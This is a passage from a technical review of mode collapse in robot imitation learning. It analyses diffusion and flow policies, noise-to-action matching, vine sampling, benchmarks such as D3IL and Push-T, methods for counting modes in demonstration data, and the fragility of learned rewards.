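The small number of dimensions matters most for adversarial methods, which can recover a missing mode only if the policy reaches it by chance. On a plane, a random first step has a 25% chance of pointing within 45 degrees of a particular goal. In the 14-dimensional space of joint targets that ACT controls, the chance is about 0.16%. Random exploration finds all four goals in Lee and colleagues' world, but it would rarely find even one in 14 dimensions.

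Toy experts also take little effort to run and behave consistently. Lee and colleagues had about 75 demonstrations for each goal, and Datres and colleagues had up to 500 for each route, both in environments with two-dimensional movement. The robot-arm obstacle task in *Information Maximizing Curriculum* had only four human demonstrations for each of its 24 routes. With so few examples, a learner has to distinguish separate ways of doing the task from variation caused by an unsteady human hand.

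## Experiments with balanced demonstrations on robot tasks

Robot tasks are seldom as symmetric as toy problems on a plane, but researchers can build in some symmetry. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang and colleagues balanced five simulated tasks and two tasks for a physical humanoid, and standard diffusion policies lost modes on all seven. Another group trained policies to copy a motion planner and traced a similar loss of variety to the way researchers build robot datasets. This cause differs from the one in the balanced tasks, and both can affect the same policy.

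### How to balance a robot task

In Push-T, a round pusher slides a T-shaped block into a marked position. The block starts half a turn from its target orientation, so the pusher can rotate it either way. Stack Blocks and Place Bread use a simulated two-armed robot, and their two modes differ in which arm goes first. Place Shoe and Rotate QR Code have four modes each, because either arm can do the task in either of two directions. The humanoid puts a banana on a plate or a can in a bin, with its left or right hand.

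A policy might choose one of several equally good modes more often because that mode is more common in the dataset, more common in the batches sampled during training, or easier from the starting position. To control for these causes, Zhang and colleagues used mirrored demonstrations to balance the modes in each simulated task, approximately over the whole dataset and exactly in every training batch. They started each test from a position that left all modes feasible and favoured none.

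The humanoid tasks were less tightly controlled than the simulated tasks. Each had 80 teleoperated demonstrations, split equally between the hands, but only the simulated tasks had mirrored batches. If the operator was better with one hand, that hand's demonstrations may have been easier to learn.

The table compares standard diffusion policies with "matched" policies, which Zhang and colleagues trained with the remedy described below. With two modes, "rarest mode" means the one each run used less. With four, it means the one the standard policies used least overall.

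| Task | Modes | Training runs | Rarest mode, standard → matched | Success, standard → matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 10 | 2.4% → 35.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% (target area covered) |
| Stack Blocks | 2 | 3 | 3.3% → 20.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Place Bread | 2 | 3 | 4.4% → 33.3% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Place Shoe | 4 | 3 | 0% → 16.0% | 100% → 93.3% |
| Rotate QR Code | 4 | 3 | 0% → 11.1% | 86.7% → 73.3% |
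| Humanoid, banana | 2 | 1 | 0% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Humanoid, can | 2 | 1 | 0% → 50% | 100% → 90% |

On average, 97.6% of a standard policy's rollouts on Push-T were on one side. The preferred side varied between the ten runs, so the task does not explain the preference. The policies still covered about 95% of the target area, and on three other tasks the standard policy succeeded every time, so an evaluation that recorded only success would have missed the collapse.

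The humanoid results show that collapse can happen on a physical robot, but not how often, because each task had only one standard training run. Even if each run had only a 50% chance of collapsing, both runs would collapse a quarter of the time.

On each four-mode task, one mode never appeared in the standard policies' rollouts. That mode was not necessarily harder to learn, because if each of three runs kept two of the four modes at random, some mode would have a 47% chance of being missing from all three.

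### What averaging hides in the QR-code task

For Rotate QR Code, Zhang and colleagues give the average share of each mode and its standard error over three runs. With 15 rollouts per run, only one set of counts fits these figures:

| Standard policy | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 | Total variation from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Another run | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
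| Another run | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All runs pooled | 26 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0.43 |

The pooled score of 0.43 is lower than the average score of 0.49 because one run's preference for mode 2 partly offsets the other runs' preference for mode 1. The pooled counts also suggest that the policy uses its second mode about a third of the time, although one run used it only once.

Averages also make the remedy look more effective than it was. The matched policies attempted the missing mode five times, but the standard error implies that four of these attempts came from one run and one from another, so the third run still never used it.

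### Why the trained network loses a mode

The diffusion procedure itself was not at fault, since the ideal version that Zhang and colleagues computed from the expert's actions kept both directions on Push-T. That version replaces the trained network with an exact denoiser, a formula that gives the best possible prediction of the clean action from a noisy one. In its simplest form, for a noisy input x at noise level σ, the prediction is a weighted average of the recorded action chunks aᵢ:

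prediction = Σ wᵢ aᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/(2σ²)).

The recorded chunks closest to x get the most weight. As σ falls, the weight shifts from chunks in both directions to chunks in just one.

The trained networks responded much less to changes in the noise than the exact denoiser did. Zhang and colleagues moved the noisy input along the line between the centres of the two modes, at the noise level where the modes begin to separate, and measured how far the prediction moved. It moved 4.29 units for the exact denoiser and 0.24 units for the trained networks, or 5.6% as much. Different noise samples therefore led to nearly the same action. With 256 samples, three of the ten trained policies produced chunks that all matched a single recorded one.

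A simplified example shows how a weak response to the input can lead to collapse. Suppose the modes are at −1 and +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. For inputs of −1 and +1, the exact denoiser predicts −0.76 and +0.76. A network that responds only 5.6% as strongly predicts about −0.04 and +0.04. If a small training error shifts both predictions by −0.1, they become −0.14 and −0.06, so both are now closer to the mode at −1. Later steps start from these shifted results and can strengthen the bias.

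Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak response to the random pairing of noise with actions. Ordinary training draws new noise for each action chunk regardless of what the chunk does. The paths from noise to clockwise and counterclockwise pushes therefore cross, as in the flow policy described earlier, and the network learns to predict something in between. But random pairing can't be the whole explanation, because the exact denoiser is the best solution to the same training problem and keeps both modes. More plausibly, random pairing makes the right function hard to learn, because the network must change its prediction steeply between the modes, as the Lipschitz bound also requires.

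### Matching noise to actions

The remedy changes only which noise goes with which action during training:

1. Draw as many noise vectors as there are action chunks in the batch.
2. Rescale the action chunks so that each of their numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance between chunks and noise, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
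4. Train the network on these pairs in the usual way.

Suppose a batch contains two left passes at −1 and two right passes at +1, and the noise values are −1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The closest pairing matches the negative noise values to the left passes and the positive ones to the right passes. Over many batches, the network learns to associate negative noise with going left, so it no longer has to separate a blend of the two sides. On Push-T, this matching raised the network's response to the noise from 5.6% to about 45% of the exact denoiser's.

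The rarer direction rose from 2.4% to 35% of rollouts on average, but few individual runs may have been close to 35%. The standard error over ten runs is 7.6 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between runs. That is about the largest possible spread when the more common direction averages 65% and, by definition, can't fall below 50%. It fits seven evenly split runs and three that still used only one direction, in which case the remedy fully restored balance in most runs and failed in the rest.

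Gains were also uneven on the other tasks. On Stack Blocks, all three matched runs split 16 to 4. A balanced policy would split at least that unevenly in only about 1% of runs, so the policies still had a preference. On Place Shoe, the matched runs had an average total variation of 0.14, below the 0.18 that a perfectly balanced policy would average over 15 rollouts, so the test found no remaining imbalance.

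Success fell in five of the six tasks scored by success rate and rose in none, though no single task has enough rollouts to establish a loss. The percentages imply that total failures rose from 13 to 28, with 235 rollouts for each method. A developer who needs only one reliable way of doing the task may therefore prefer the standard policy.

How well the remedy works also depends on when matching starts. On Push-T, starting from the beginning gave almost the same balance as starting at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but it reduced coverage of the target area from 95.4% to 90.3%. Waiting until epoch 100 let the preferred side grow from 65% to 77% of rollouts. Zhang and colleagues therefore start matching at the first checkpoint where the task score reaches 60%, provided that every mode still appears in the rollouts. The training step needs no labels, and they describe the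 method as label-free, but someone has to know the modes and label the test rollouts to apply this rule.

Matching may cause another problem when a batch mixes different situations. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (Al-Jarrah, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train policies that reproduce the expert's action distribution at each observation, in which the noise paired with each observation is drawn independently of it. Matching breaks this independence. If the expert always turns left at one observation and right at another, the first gets mostly negative noise and the second mostly positive noise. At deployment, either observation can come with either kind of noise, so the policy often faces combinations that it rarely saw in training.

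Al-Jarrah and colleagues do not discuss noise matching, but they broke the same independence in another way, by starting each new action chunk from the previous one. This performed markedly worse in preliminary experiments. A similar effect could account for some of the extra failures on the robot tasks, but Zhang and colleagues did not test for it.

### Data that never show the modes together

Some datasets never show two modes for the same observation. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording contains only what the expert did in each situation, not what else it might have done. Separate recordings almost never share an observation, as in the sparse kitchen data that Pan and colleagues studied. A dataset can therefore contain both modes in equal numbers and still pair each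 observation with only one.

They tested this by changing the data while keeping the training method the same. In their artificial task, both observations and actions are lists of 16 numbers. One number in the observation sets the positions of four equally likely intervals, or modes, and an action is valid if its first number falls in any of them. Each dataset had 1,000 actions: 1 for each of 1,000 observations, 10 for each of 100, or 100 for each of 10. Ten actions for the same observation cover 3.8 of the four modes on average.

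At observations from the training data, the scaled entropy of the policy's modes was 0 when it was trained on one action per observation and 1 when it was trained on a hundred. The single-action policy had memorised one action for each observation, so drawing 100 samples from it reached hardly any more modes than drawing 10.

Chew Chia and colleagues use a simple inequality to separate the effect of the data from the effect of training. Let A be the distance between the policy's action distribution and the actions recorded for an observation, and let B be the distance between those recorded actions and the expert's full distribution. Then

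B − A ≤ distance from policy to expert ≤ B + A.

A policy that memorises its data has a small A, so its distance from the expert is close to B. More training can't reduce B, but recording more actions per observation usually does.

The training set-up strongly encouraged memorisation, because each policy trained for 5 million steps on batches of 256, or more than a million passes through the 1,000 actions. With 100,000 actions, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others in entropy and distance from the expert. A single action per observation is therefore enough when there are many nearby observations and the network generalises between them.

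The entropy results are harder to interpret for observations outside the training data. Chew Chia and colleagues set the entropy to 0 when fewer than 15 of 1,000 draws were valid, which happened in 58% of these tests for the single-action policy. A low average entropy in these tests therefore partly reflects invalid actions rather than a preference for one mode.

Chew Chia and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, in which a simulated arm with a suction gripper unloads four boxes from a truck. The expert is a motion planner that considers possible grasps in random order, so it may choose a different box or approach each time. The ordinary dataset records one plan as the planner carries it out. For the other dataset, they paused at a random 10% of time steps and used the planner to generate ten plans from each of those states, a method they call *vine sampling*. Both datasets had 370,000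 training examples from the same 2,000 loading problems.

At one state in a new problem, ten samples from the vine policy reached three of the planner's four grasps, while ten from the ordinary policy all approached the same one. Over 507 test states, the vine policy's actions were also closer to the planner's and more varied. This variety helped when a simulator chose the best of several proposed actions. Performance was much better with 10 proposals from the vine policy than with 100 from the ordinary policy.

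Chew Chia and colleagues trained only one policy on each dataset, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. Vine sampling was also slow, taking 55 seconds per episode on a 96-core machine, compared with 1.8 seconds for ordinary recording. It also requires an expert that can act repeatedly from the same state, which is easy for a planner or in a simulator but usually impossible for a person guiding a physical robot.

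### Lost in training or missing from the data

The exact denoiser helps distinguish the two causes on Push-T. It produced both directions from expert actions recorded for a single observation, so the data contained both directions for that observation. The trained policies still used almost only one, which points to a failure of training. In the truck task, Chew Chia and colleagues trained both policies with the same network and settings, and changing the data was enough to increase variety.

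The distinction affects which remedy could work. If a network has memorised one action for each observation, matching that action to different noise does not give the network a second action. Vine sampling supplies the missing actions, but a policy trained on them may still fail to learn every mode.

The artificial task also limits how far the Push-T explanation applies. Chew Chia and colleagues paired noise with actions at random, as is usual, and their policy with 100 actions per observation still used all four modes evenly, so random pairing doesn't always cause collapse. It may do so only when the modes are hard for the network to learn to separate. This task may have been an easy case because the datasets were small and training was very long.

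To find out why a new policy uses only one mode, one could run it several times, with fresh noise each time, on an observation for which the dataset contains many examples of both modes. If it still uses only one, the other was lost in training. If the dataset has no such observation, the first step is to collect several expert actions from the same state.

### Do other groups find the same collapse?

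Other 2026 papers on diffusion and flow policies give only partial support. In the closest test, Jia, An and colleagues (*MARS Policy*, 2026) collected balanced demonstrations for four tasks on physical robots. In one task, a robot could pick up a cup by its rim or its handle, with 100 demonstrations of each. Their method adds noise mainly where the expert's actions vary. They scored balance as twice the number of successes in the rarer mode, divided by all successes.

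The standard flow policy was only slightly less balanced than Jia and colleagues' method on three of the four tasks, so it had not generally collapsed. But on the cup task, the standard policy drifted towards one mode when they cut the demonstrations from 200 to 50 or extended training to 800 epochs. Their method kept a balance score of 0.8 in both cases. These tests used only 10 or 20 rollouts per policy. With 10 successes, a perfectly balanced policy would average about 0.75, so a score of 0.8 is as good as one could expect.

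The same laboratory also found good coverage in a simulated navigation task with four routes. In *MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a standard flow policy completed the routes 188, 242, 267 and 242 times in 1,000 rollouts. When Ma and colleagues shifted the starting noise towards values typical of the lowest route, that route's share rose from about 20% to 62%. At least some of the variety therefore came from the starting noise rather than from small deviations along the way.

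Their robot tests nevertheless include what looks like a collapsed policy. They trained a flow policy to open one of two drawers, with the desired mode given as an input. It opened the lower drawer in 85% of the trials that requested it, but never opened the upper one when requested. A policy that kept both modes but ignored the input would have opened each drawer about half the time. Giving each mode its own region of starting noise raised the success rates to 90% and 75%. However, this method needs mode labels in training, and the result shows that a policy can use a mode on request, not that it would do so unprompted.

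*Source-Lifted Flow Matching* offers evidence against a general collapse. It replayed a simulated obstacle-avoidance run up to a point where several routes were still open, then continued it twice with different noise. With a standard flow policy, 28.6% of these pairs succeeded by two different routes. The policy could therefore succeed in more than one way from the same state, although this test used ordinary human demonstrations rather than balanced ones.

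Results are more consistent on the effect of long training. Standard policies became less balanced as training continued on the simulated tasks of Zhang and colleagues. The ordinary truck-unloading policy was also more varied at 20,000 steps than at 100,000, and the earlier checkpoint performed about as well without search. Together with the cup task, these results make early stopping an easy first remedy to try, but an incomplete one, since the early truck policy still matched the planner less closely than the vine policy did.

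Recovering a missing behaviour does not by itself show that a policy collapsed. In *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies*, Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv (2026) steered their starting policy towards unusual actions and repaired the results, which recovered a left turn that the policy never made. But they had deliberately trained that policy only on right turns, so the absence of left turns matched the demonstrations.

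## Surveys of robot benchmarks: how many behaviours the data contain

Recent surveys of benchmarks cast doubt on two assumptions behind a common explanation for the success of diffusion and flow policies: that ordinary demonstrations contain several actions for the same situation, and that policies perform better because they reproduce them. Researchers have generally expected human demonstrations to contain many behaviour modes, because people who guide a robot differ in skill, habits and the order in which they do things. Many have credited the success of these policies to this variety, reasoning that plain regression fails because it averages the modes, while a generative policy keeps them apart. Pan and colleagues list this idea among five common explanations for the policies' success.

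### D3IL, a benchmark with known modes

Jia and colleagues built D3IL because they thought existing benchmarks were poor tests of varied behaviour. Push-T has at most two solutions. A scripted policy produced the Block-Push demonstrations, so they lack human variation. A policy can solve Kitchen while reacting little to sensory feedback. Recent methods had also achieved near-perfect scores on these tasks.

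D3IL has five tasks for a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations from several people:

| Task | What the robot does | Modes | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Reaches a finish line past six obstacles | 24 routes | 96 |
| Aligning | Pushes a hollow box into a set position | 2 (from inside or outside) | 1,000 |
| Pushing | Pushes two blocks into two zones | 4 | 2,000 |
| Sorting | Sorts up to six blocks by colour | 20 orders for six blocks | 1,600 for six blocks |
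| Stacking | Stacks three blocks | 6 orders | about 1,000 |

Each mode is an event that a program can recognise, such as which block the robot moves first. Jia and colleagues collected about the same number of demonstrations of each mode, then compared eleven methods, training each six times. The table gives success, then entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, for five methods that observe the positions of objects directly. The Stacking column counts runs that stack at least one block.

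| Method | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.83 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.86 / 0 | 0.24 / 0 |
| Hidden code (ACT) | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| Clustered actions | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.16 / 0.23 |
| Diffusion | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.22 |
| Diffusion with action chunks | 0.90 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.76 |

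Diffusion policies covered most of the modes on the first three tasks, but this did little to raise their success rates. ACT had the highest success rate on Aligning and Pushing but almost no variety in its behaviour. The regression and plain diffusion policies in the table use the same type of network, and their success rates on these two tasks differ by at most about one percentage point.

Regression also rarely failed by averaging on the Avoiding task. Every attempt starts from the same point, so a deterministic policy should always succeed or always fail. The reported standard deviation of 0.408 is what six training runs would give if five always succeeded and one always failed. Five of the six policies had therefore found a safe route, although the data contained 24.

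On Stacking, by contrast, diffusion succeeded almost four times as often as regression with the same network. Its advantage may have more to do with precision than with variety, because the task demands more dexterity than the others and the diffusion policy had an entropy of only 0.22 there. Regression could also have done worse because it averaged different stacking orders.

In sorting six blocks, one of the hardest tasks, no method that observed object positions succeeded in more than 3% of runs. Policies that used camera images reached 75%, but their entropy was at most 0.40, well below what a balanced policy would score even with so few rollouts.

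A policy can have an entropy below 1 without having lost any of the experts' behaviours. The Aligning demonstrations are balanced over the whole dataset, but the box starts in a different place each time, and people may prefer to push from the inside at some starts and from the outside at others. A policy that copied those preferences perfectly would score below 1, because the score is calculated separately for each start. Avoiding has a single start, so its scores are easier to interpret.

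### What later work found with D3IL

Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, used the Avoiding task to check what happens when a flow policy turns noise into an action in one step instead of several. With one step, three of their policies followed a single route while succeeding in at least 99.5% of runs, so measuring success alone would not have revealed the lost routes. Another policy, the large robot model π0.5, went from 19 routes to 8.

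The loss follows from how flow policies work. At the start of the procedure, the input is pure noise x, which contains no information about the demonstrated action. The best prediction of the velocity is therefore the average action minus x. One full step from x then gives

x + (average action − x) = average action.

A perfectly trained flow policy that takes a single step is thus the same as regression. It can still succeed if the average action is safe in each situation. π0.5 probably kept its eight routes because its network is not perfectly trained and still responds to the noise.

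D3IL has also been used to detect policies that switch modes partway through a task. *Diffusion Policy* introduced action chunks partly to prevent this, but a policy can still switch when it predicts its next chunk. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) measured how often consecutive chunks on the Avoiding task belonged to different modes at the same stage of the course. Its method of choosing the noise reduced the rate from 4.0% to 3.2% and raised success from 73% to 79%.

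Like the symmetric toy worlds, D3IL's balanced data can't show whether a learner copies an expert's preferences. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) therefore made unbalanced versions of Avoiding and Aligning to test whether a learner can reproduce a particular distribution of behaviours.

### Plain regression with the same network

D3IL's designers put the modes there on purpose, so D3IL can't be used to measure how varied ordinary robot data are. Pan and colleagues studied this question using 28 common benchmarks, including Push-T, Kitchen, the multi-task suite LIBERO and the manipulation suite Meta-World. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured flow and diffusion policies by giving them better networks, so they trained regression policies on the same networks, with the noise and time inputs fixed at zero.

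Flow policies were more than 5% better than regression on only a handful of tasks. These tasks need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, where the robot has to insert one part into another. On the longest LIBERO tasks, regression succeeded in 78% of runs and flow in 82%, and on another LIBERO group regression was slightly ahead. The choice of network often mattered more than the choice between regression and flow. On Tool-Hang, the best success rate for regression ranged from 31% to 73% across three network designs.

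Policies with equal success rates could still differ in how varied their actions are, so Pan and colleagues also examined the actions themselves. They chose states where several modes seemed most likely: the axis of symmetry of the block in Push-T, the start of Kitchen, and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang. In each case, the flow policy's samples formed a single cluster. In Push-T, they all went to the same side of the block.

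Next, they replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. At the obstacle from the earlier examples, this would turn a policy that uses both sides into one that drives straight ahead. On the robot tasks it made little difference:

| Task | Success with a random sample | Success with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

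The one-step results of Sujit and colleagues amount to a similar test on larger models, since an ideal single step also produces the mean. In their 36 simulated comparisons, one step and several steps performed equivalently in 23, several steps performed better in four, and one step performed better in two. The rest were inconclusive.

A policy can match the advantage of flow on a precise task without varying its actions in a given state. Pan and colleagues built a policy that predicts an action and then refines it once. During training, the second prediction starts from the expert's action mixed with a little noise, so the network learns to correct imperfect first guesses. When deployed, the policy uses no randomness and gives one action per observation. On Tool-Hang, average success across three network designs was about 40% for regression, 70% for flow and 76% for the two-step policy.

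Pan and colleagues' test with a deterministic expert is less conclusive. They recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so each state had only one action. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%, but the gap was less than half what it had been with the original human data, 78% to 58%. They allow that the human data may contain some "hidden" multimodality. The gap may also have shrunk because a network's actions are smoother than human ones and easier for regression to learn.

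### Switching between modes instead of choosing

The Kitchen demonstrations vary in the order of their sub-tasks. In the rollouts that Pan and colleagues counted, regression reproduced this variety about as well as flow. Datres and colleagues found similar results, with an entropy of completed orders of 3.43 bits for regression and 3.08 for flow. On a block-pushing task with two possible orders, regression's orders had an entropy of 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and it completed an average of 1.99 of the two goals.

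A deterministic policy can steer both ways around an obstacle by switching sharply between actions, for example by steering left whenever the vehicle is left of the centre line and right otherwise. Suppose two demonstrations approach the obstacle 1 cm either side of that line, and each steers towards its own side. They are consistent with this rule, which plain regression can learn with no error, but equally consistent with an expert who might go either way from either position.

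Pan and colleagues think robot data are too sparse to show how many behaviours they contain, because observations have many dimensions. Even a coarse grid with two points per dimension has 2^d points in d dimensions.

The size of d can be misleading, though. The Push-T observations of Datres and colleagues contain 24 numbers, so a grid with two points per dimension would have about 17 million points, compared with 206 demonstrations. But five numbers, the positions of the pusher and the block and the block's angle, determine almost everything else. A grid over those five would have 32 points with two per dimension, or 100,000 with ten. Whether Push-T is sparse therefore depends on how finely a policy needs to distinguish situations. The block-pushing data have six dimensions and 600 demonstrations, so sparsity is a less obvious explanation there.

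The start of Kitchen also does not fit easily with a simple version of this argument. Demonstrations with different first sub-tasks begin from much the same arrangement, yet the flow policy's samples formed one cluster. The network may have learned to tell the demonstrations apart by tiny differences in the observation, or training may have lost modes that were in the data.

### Counting modes directly

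These experiments infer what the data contain from how policies behave. Datres and colleagues instead estimate the number of modes from the demonstrations. For a chosen state, their procedure works as follows:

1. Take the most similar state from each other demonstration, and keep those within a set radius. A radius of 0.5 means that the coordinates differ by half a standard deviation on average (more exactly, in root mean square).
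2. Collect the next 10 or 30 actions from each of these states, and compress each sequence to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the states and compressed actions together, then calculate the distribution of actions at the chosen state. This corrects for the fact that slightly different states call for slightly different actions.
4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution, move each one uphill to the nearest peak, and count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

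On the four navigation tasks, which have 2, 4, 16 and 16 modes, the procedure found 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. This is good evidence that it can count modes when there are many comparable demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it can find comparable states, because each task has a fixed layout and up to 1,000 demonstrations from the same start.

The table gives the average number of modes per sampled state in each robot dataset. The last column gives the range of estimates across both action lengths and radii of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

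| Dataset | 10 actions, radius 0.5 | 30 actions, radius 0.5 | Range over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.00–1.14 |
| Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.00–1.23 |
| Block-pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.10–1.16 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.01–1.12 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.47 | 2.27 | about 1.5–2.27 |

The five simulated benchmarks have close to one mode per state, and their results give little reason to think that better performance comes from covering modes. On Meta-World, a policy with a hidden code succeeded in 74% of runs and regression succeeded in 58%, although the data have only about 1.05 modes per state. On LIBERO, regression scored slightly higher than flow, at 94% against 92%.

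### Two safe places to grasp

Datres and colleagues designed the tissue-grasping task to have two modes. A surgical robot must grasp a piece of artificial bowel on either side of a sensitive area, which might represent a tumour, without touching that area. The dataset has 90 demonstrations, 45 per side, and each trained policy had 20 attempts on the physical robot. Entropy is in bits, so its maximum with two modes is 1.

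| Policy | Successes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Flow | 19 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Hidden code, penalty on each code | 17 of 20 | 0.88 |
| Hidden code, penalty on the overall distribution | 17 of 20 | 0 |

Regression averaged the two approaches and so grasped the sensitive area every time. The last policy in the table used only one side, although the limit on β does not apply to its kind of penalty, and it still succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%). This is the clearest example on a physical robot of how mode averaging differs from mode collapse, because averaging made the task impossible while collapse reduced success little, if at all. With only 20 attempts per policy, the difference between 17 and 19 successes is too small to show that covering both sides helped.

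The result fits Pan and colleagues' account of sparse data. The tissue-grasping policy observes only four numbers, which give the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper is open. Demonstrations of both approaches can therefore pass through nearly the same observation, leaving regression little information for switching between them.

### What an average near one can hide

The average number of modes over a whole dataset is a poor measure of rare decisions. Suppose a demonstration lasts 200 steps, and both directions are open for only 10 of them. The average is then 1.05, even though those 10 steps determine the whole route. The estimates for Push-T and Kitchen are consistent with such moments, and Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at points where routes branch. A separate estimate for those states would be more informative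 than the average.

Pan and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing at symmetric states, where variety was most likely. But they sampled from a trained policy, so a single cluster shows only that the policy had one mode there, even though the data may have had two.

The estimate also depends on the radius. In Kitchen, it is exactly 1.00 at a radius of 0.3 and between 1.14 and 1.23 at 0.5. A small neighbourhood may contain too few demonstrations to show a second mode, and the procedure favours simpler mixtures when it has little data. A larger one can mix situations that call for different actions, which may create modes that no expert had in any single state. No radius avoids both problems when demonstrations are few.

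The number of actions also affects the estimate. If a robot must first reach towards an object, the next 10 actions may look the same whichever side it will push from, and the difference may appear only after 30. This may be why the tissue-grasping estimate rises from 1.47 to 2.27. The higher figure exceeds the two approaches that Datres and colleagues built into the task, so the procedure sometimes splits one mode into several. The same kind of error could explain why estimates for the simulated benchmarks are slightly above 1.

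For these reasons, the estimates are better evidence of what a learner can extract from the data than of what the experts were willing to do. An expert might be willing to push the block either way from every position, but if the dataset records only one choice per position, the estimate will still be close to 1. The surveys also cover mainly simulated tasks, and Datres and colleagues leave open whether large real-robot datasets are similar.

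### Two results on Push-T

Pan and colleagues used the ordinary Push-T data, while Zhang and colleagues balanced theirs with mirrored demonstrations. Both found trained policies that strongly preferred one side of the block. In the balanced experiment, a standard policy went to one side in 97.6% of rollouts on average. Pan and colleagues attribute the missing variety to sparse data, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training.

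Both explanations can be right, because the datasets are different. Zhang and colleagues knew that their trained networks had lost one direction, because an ideal denoiser recovered both from the expert's actions. There is no such evidence that the ordinary data contain more than one behaviour. They probably contain some real choices, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a diffusion policy showed both directions and a faster, distilled version showed less variety. But given the estimate of 1.00 to 1.14 modes, such choices are probably rare in the data.

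Most of the checks that researchers run on a trained policy can't separate the two explanations:

| Check | Policy kept both modes | Policy dropped one mode | Data had only one mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample actions at a symmetric state | Two clusters | One cluster | One cluster |
| Use the mean of the samples | May fail | Works | Works |
| Train regression on the same data | May fail | May fail | Works |

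Regression is the most useful check of the three because its result depends on the data and not on what the other policy learned. In the tissue-grasping task, the collapsed policy, judged on its own, looked just like a policy trained on one-sided demonstrations, but regression's 20 failures showed that the data contained a conflict. On ordinary Push-T, regression did about as well as flow in the matched comparison, which suggests that the data contain few conflicts that matter. This is uncertain because an average action near the axis of symmetry may be harmless, since the pusher could hesitate, drift slightly to one side and then commit to it.

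Datres and colleagues did find a gap on Push-T, where regression covered 72% of the target area and flow covered 83%. But they used different networks for the two methods, so the gap could come from the networks rather than from modes in the data.

D3IL's data are also balanced, yet its diffusion policies kept much of the variety. They scored between 0.66 and 0.75 on Aligning, which has two modes, whereas a policy that sends 97.6% of its rollouts to one side would score 0.16. The tasks and networks differ, and the choice of checkpoint may also matter. For policies that observe object positions, Jia and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, which often comes before the end of training. In the balanced Push-T experiment, policies became more one-sided as training continued.

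Ordinary benchmarks are reasonable for comparing success rates but poor for detecting mode collapse. If a policy uses only one side of the block on ordinary Push-T, it may have dropped the other side, or the demonstrations may rarely have included it. If the data contain equal numbers of demonstrations of both sides from the same starting position, a missing side suggests that the learner dropped it.

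## Tests of learned rewards, from toy worlds to simulated bodies

Methods that learn a reward and train a policy on it can lose a behaviour in two ways. The learned reward may be too low for one demonstrated route, or the policy may rarely or never take a route that has a high reward. The policy's rollouts look the same in both cases. The difference matters when reusing the reward, for instance to train a policy with a better network.

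In the *retraining test*, researchers examine the reward separately by freezing it, training a new policy on it from random initial weights, and checking what that policy does.

### A good policy can leave a poor reward behind

In adversarial imitation, the reward keeps changing to correct the current policy, so its final version may be useless for training any other policy. If GAIL works perfectly, the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The reward is then the same for everything, including crashes, and a new policy can't learn anything from it.

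If GAIL stops while the policy is still collapsed, the frozen reward is misleading in a different way. For the driver in the earlier example who goes left 96% of the time, an ideal classifier gives a reward of 0.41 for left and 3.24 for right. A fresh policy that maximises this reward will always go right, even though the demonstrations were balanced between the two sides.

AIRL avoids both problems in principle by including the current policy π in its classifier:

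D(s, a) = 1/(1 + exp(log π(a|s) − r(s, a))).

With a single state and an ideal classifier, the reward r is the logarithm of the expert's probability, regardless of the current policy. In the same example, r is −0.71 for each side and −3.91 for driving straight, so the reward stays equal for the two sides even though the policy has collapsed.

Real classifiers are not ideal, and a learned reward can fail even when the policy trained alongside it does well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using rewards learned from a simulated judge's comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. A policy trained on the current reward supplied new clips. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body, they varied this policy's training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five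 new policies from scratch on each finished reward. The policy that supplied the clips improved as its training lengthened, but the new policies got worse.

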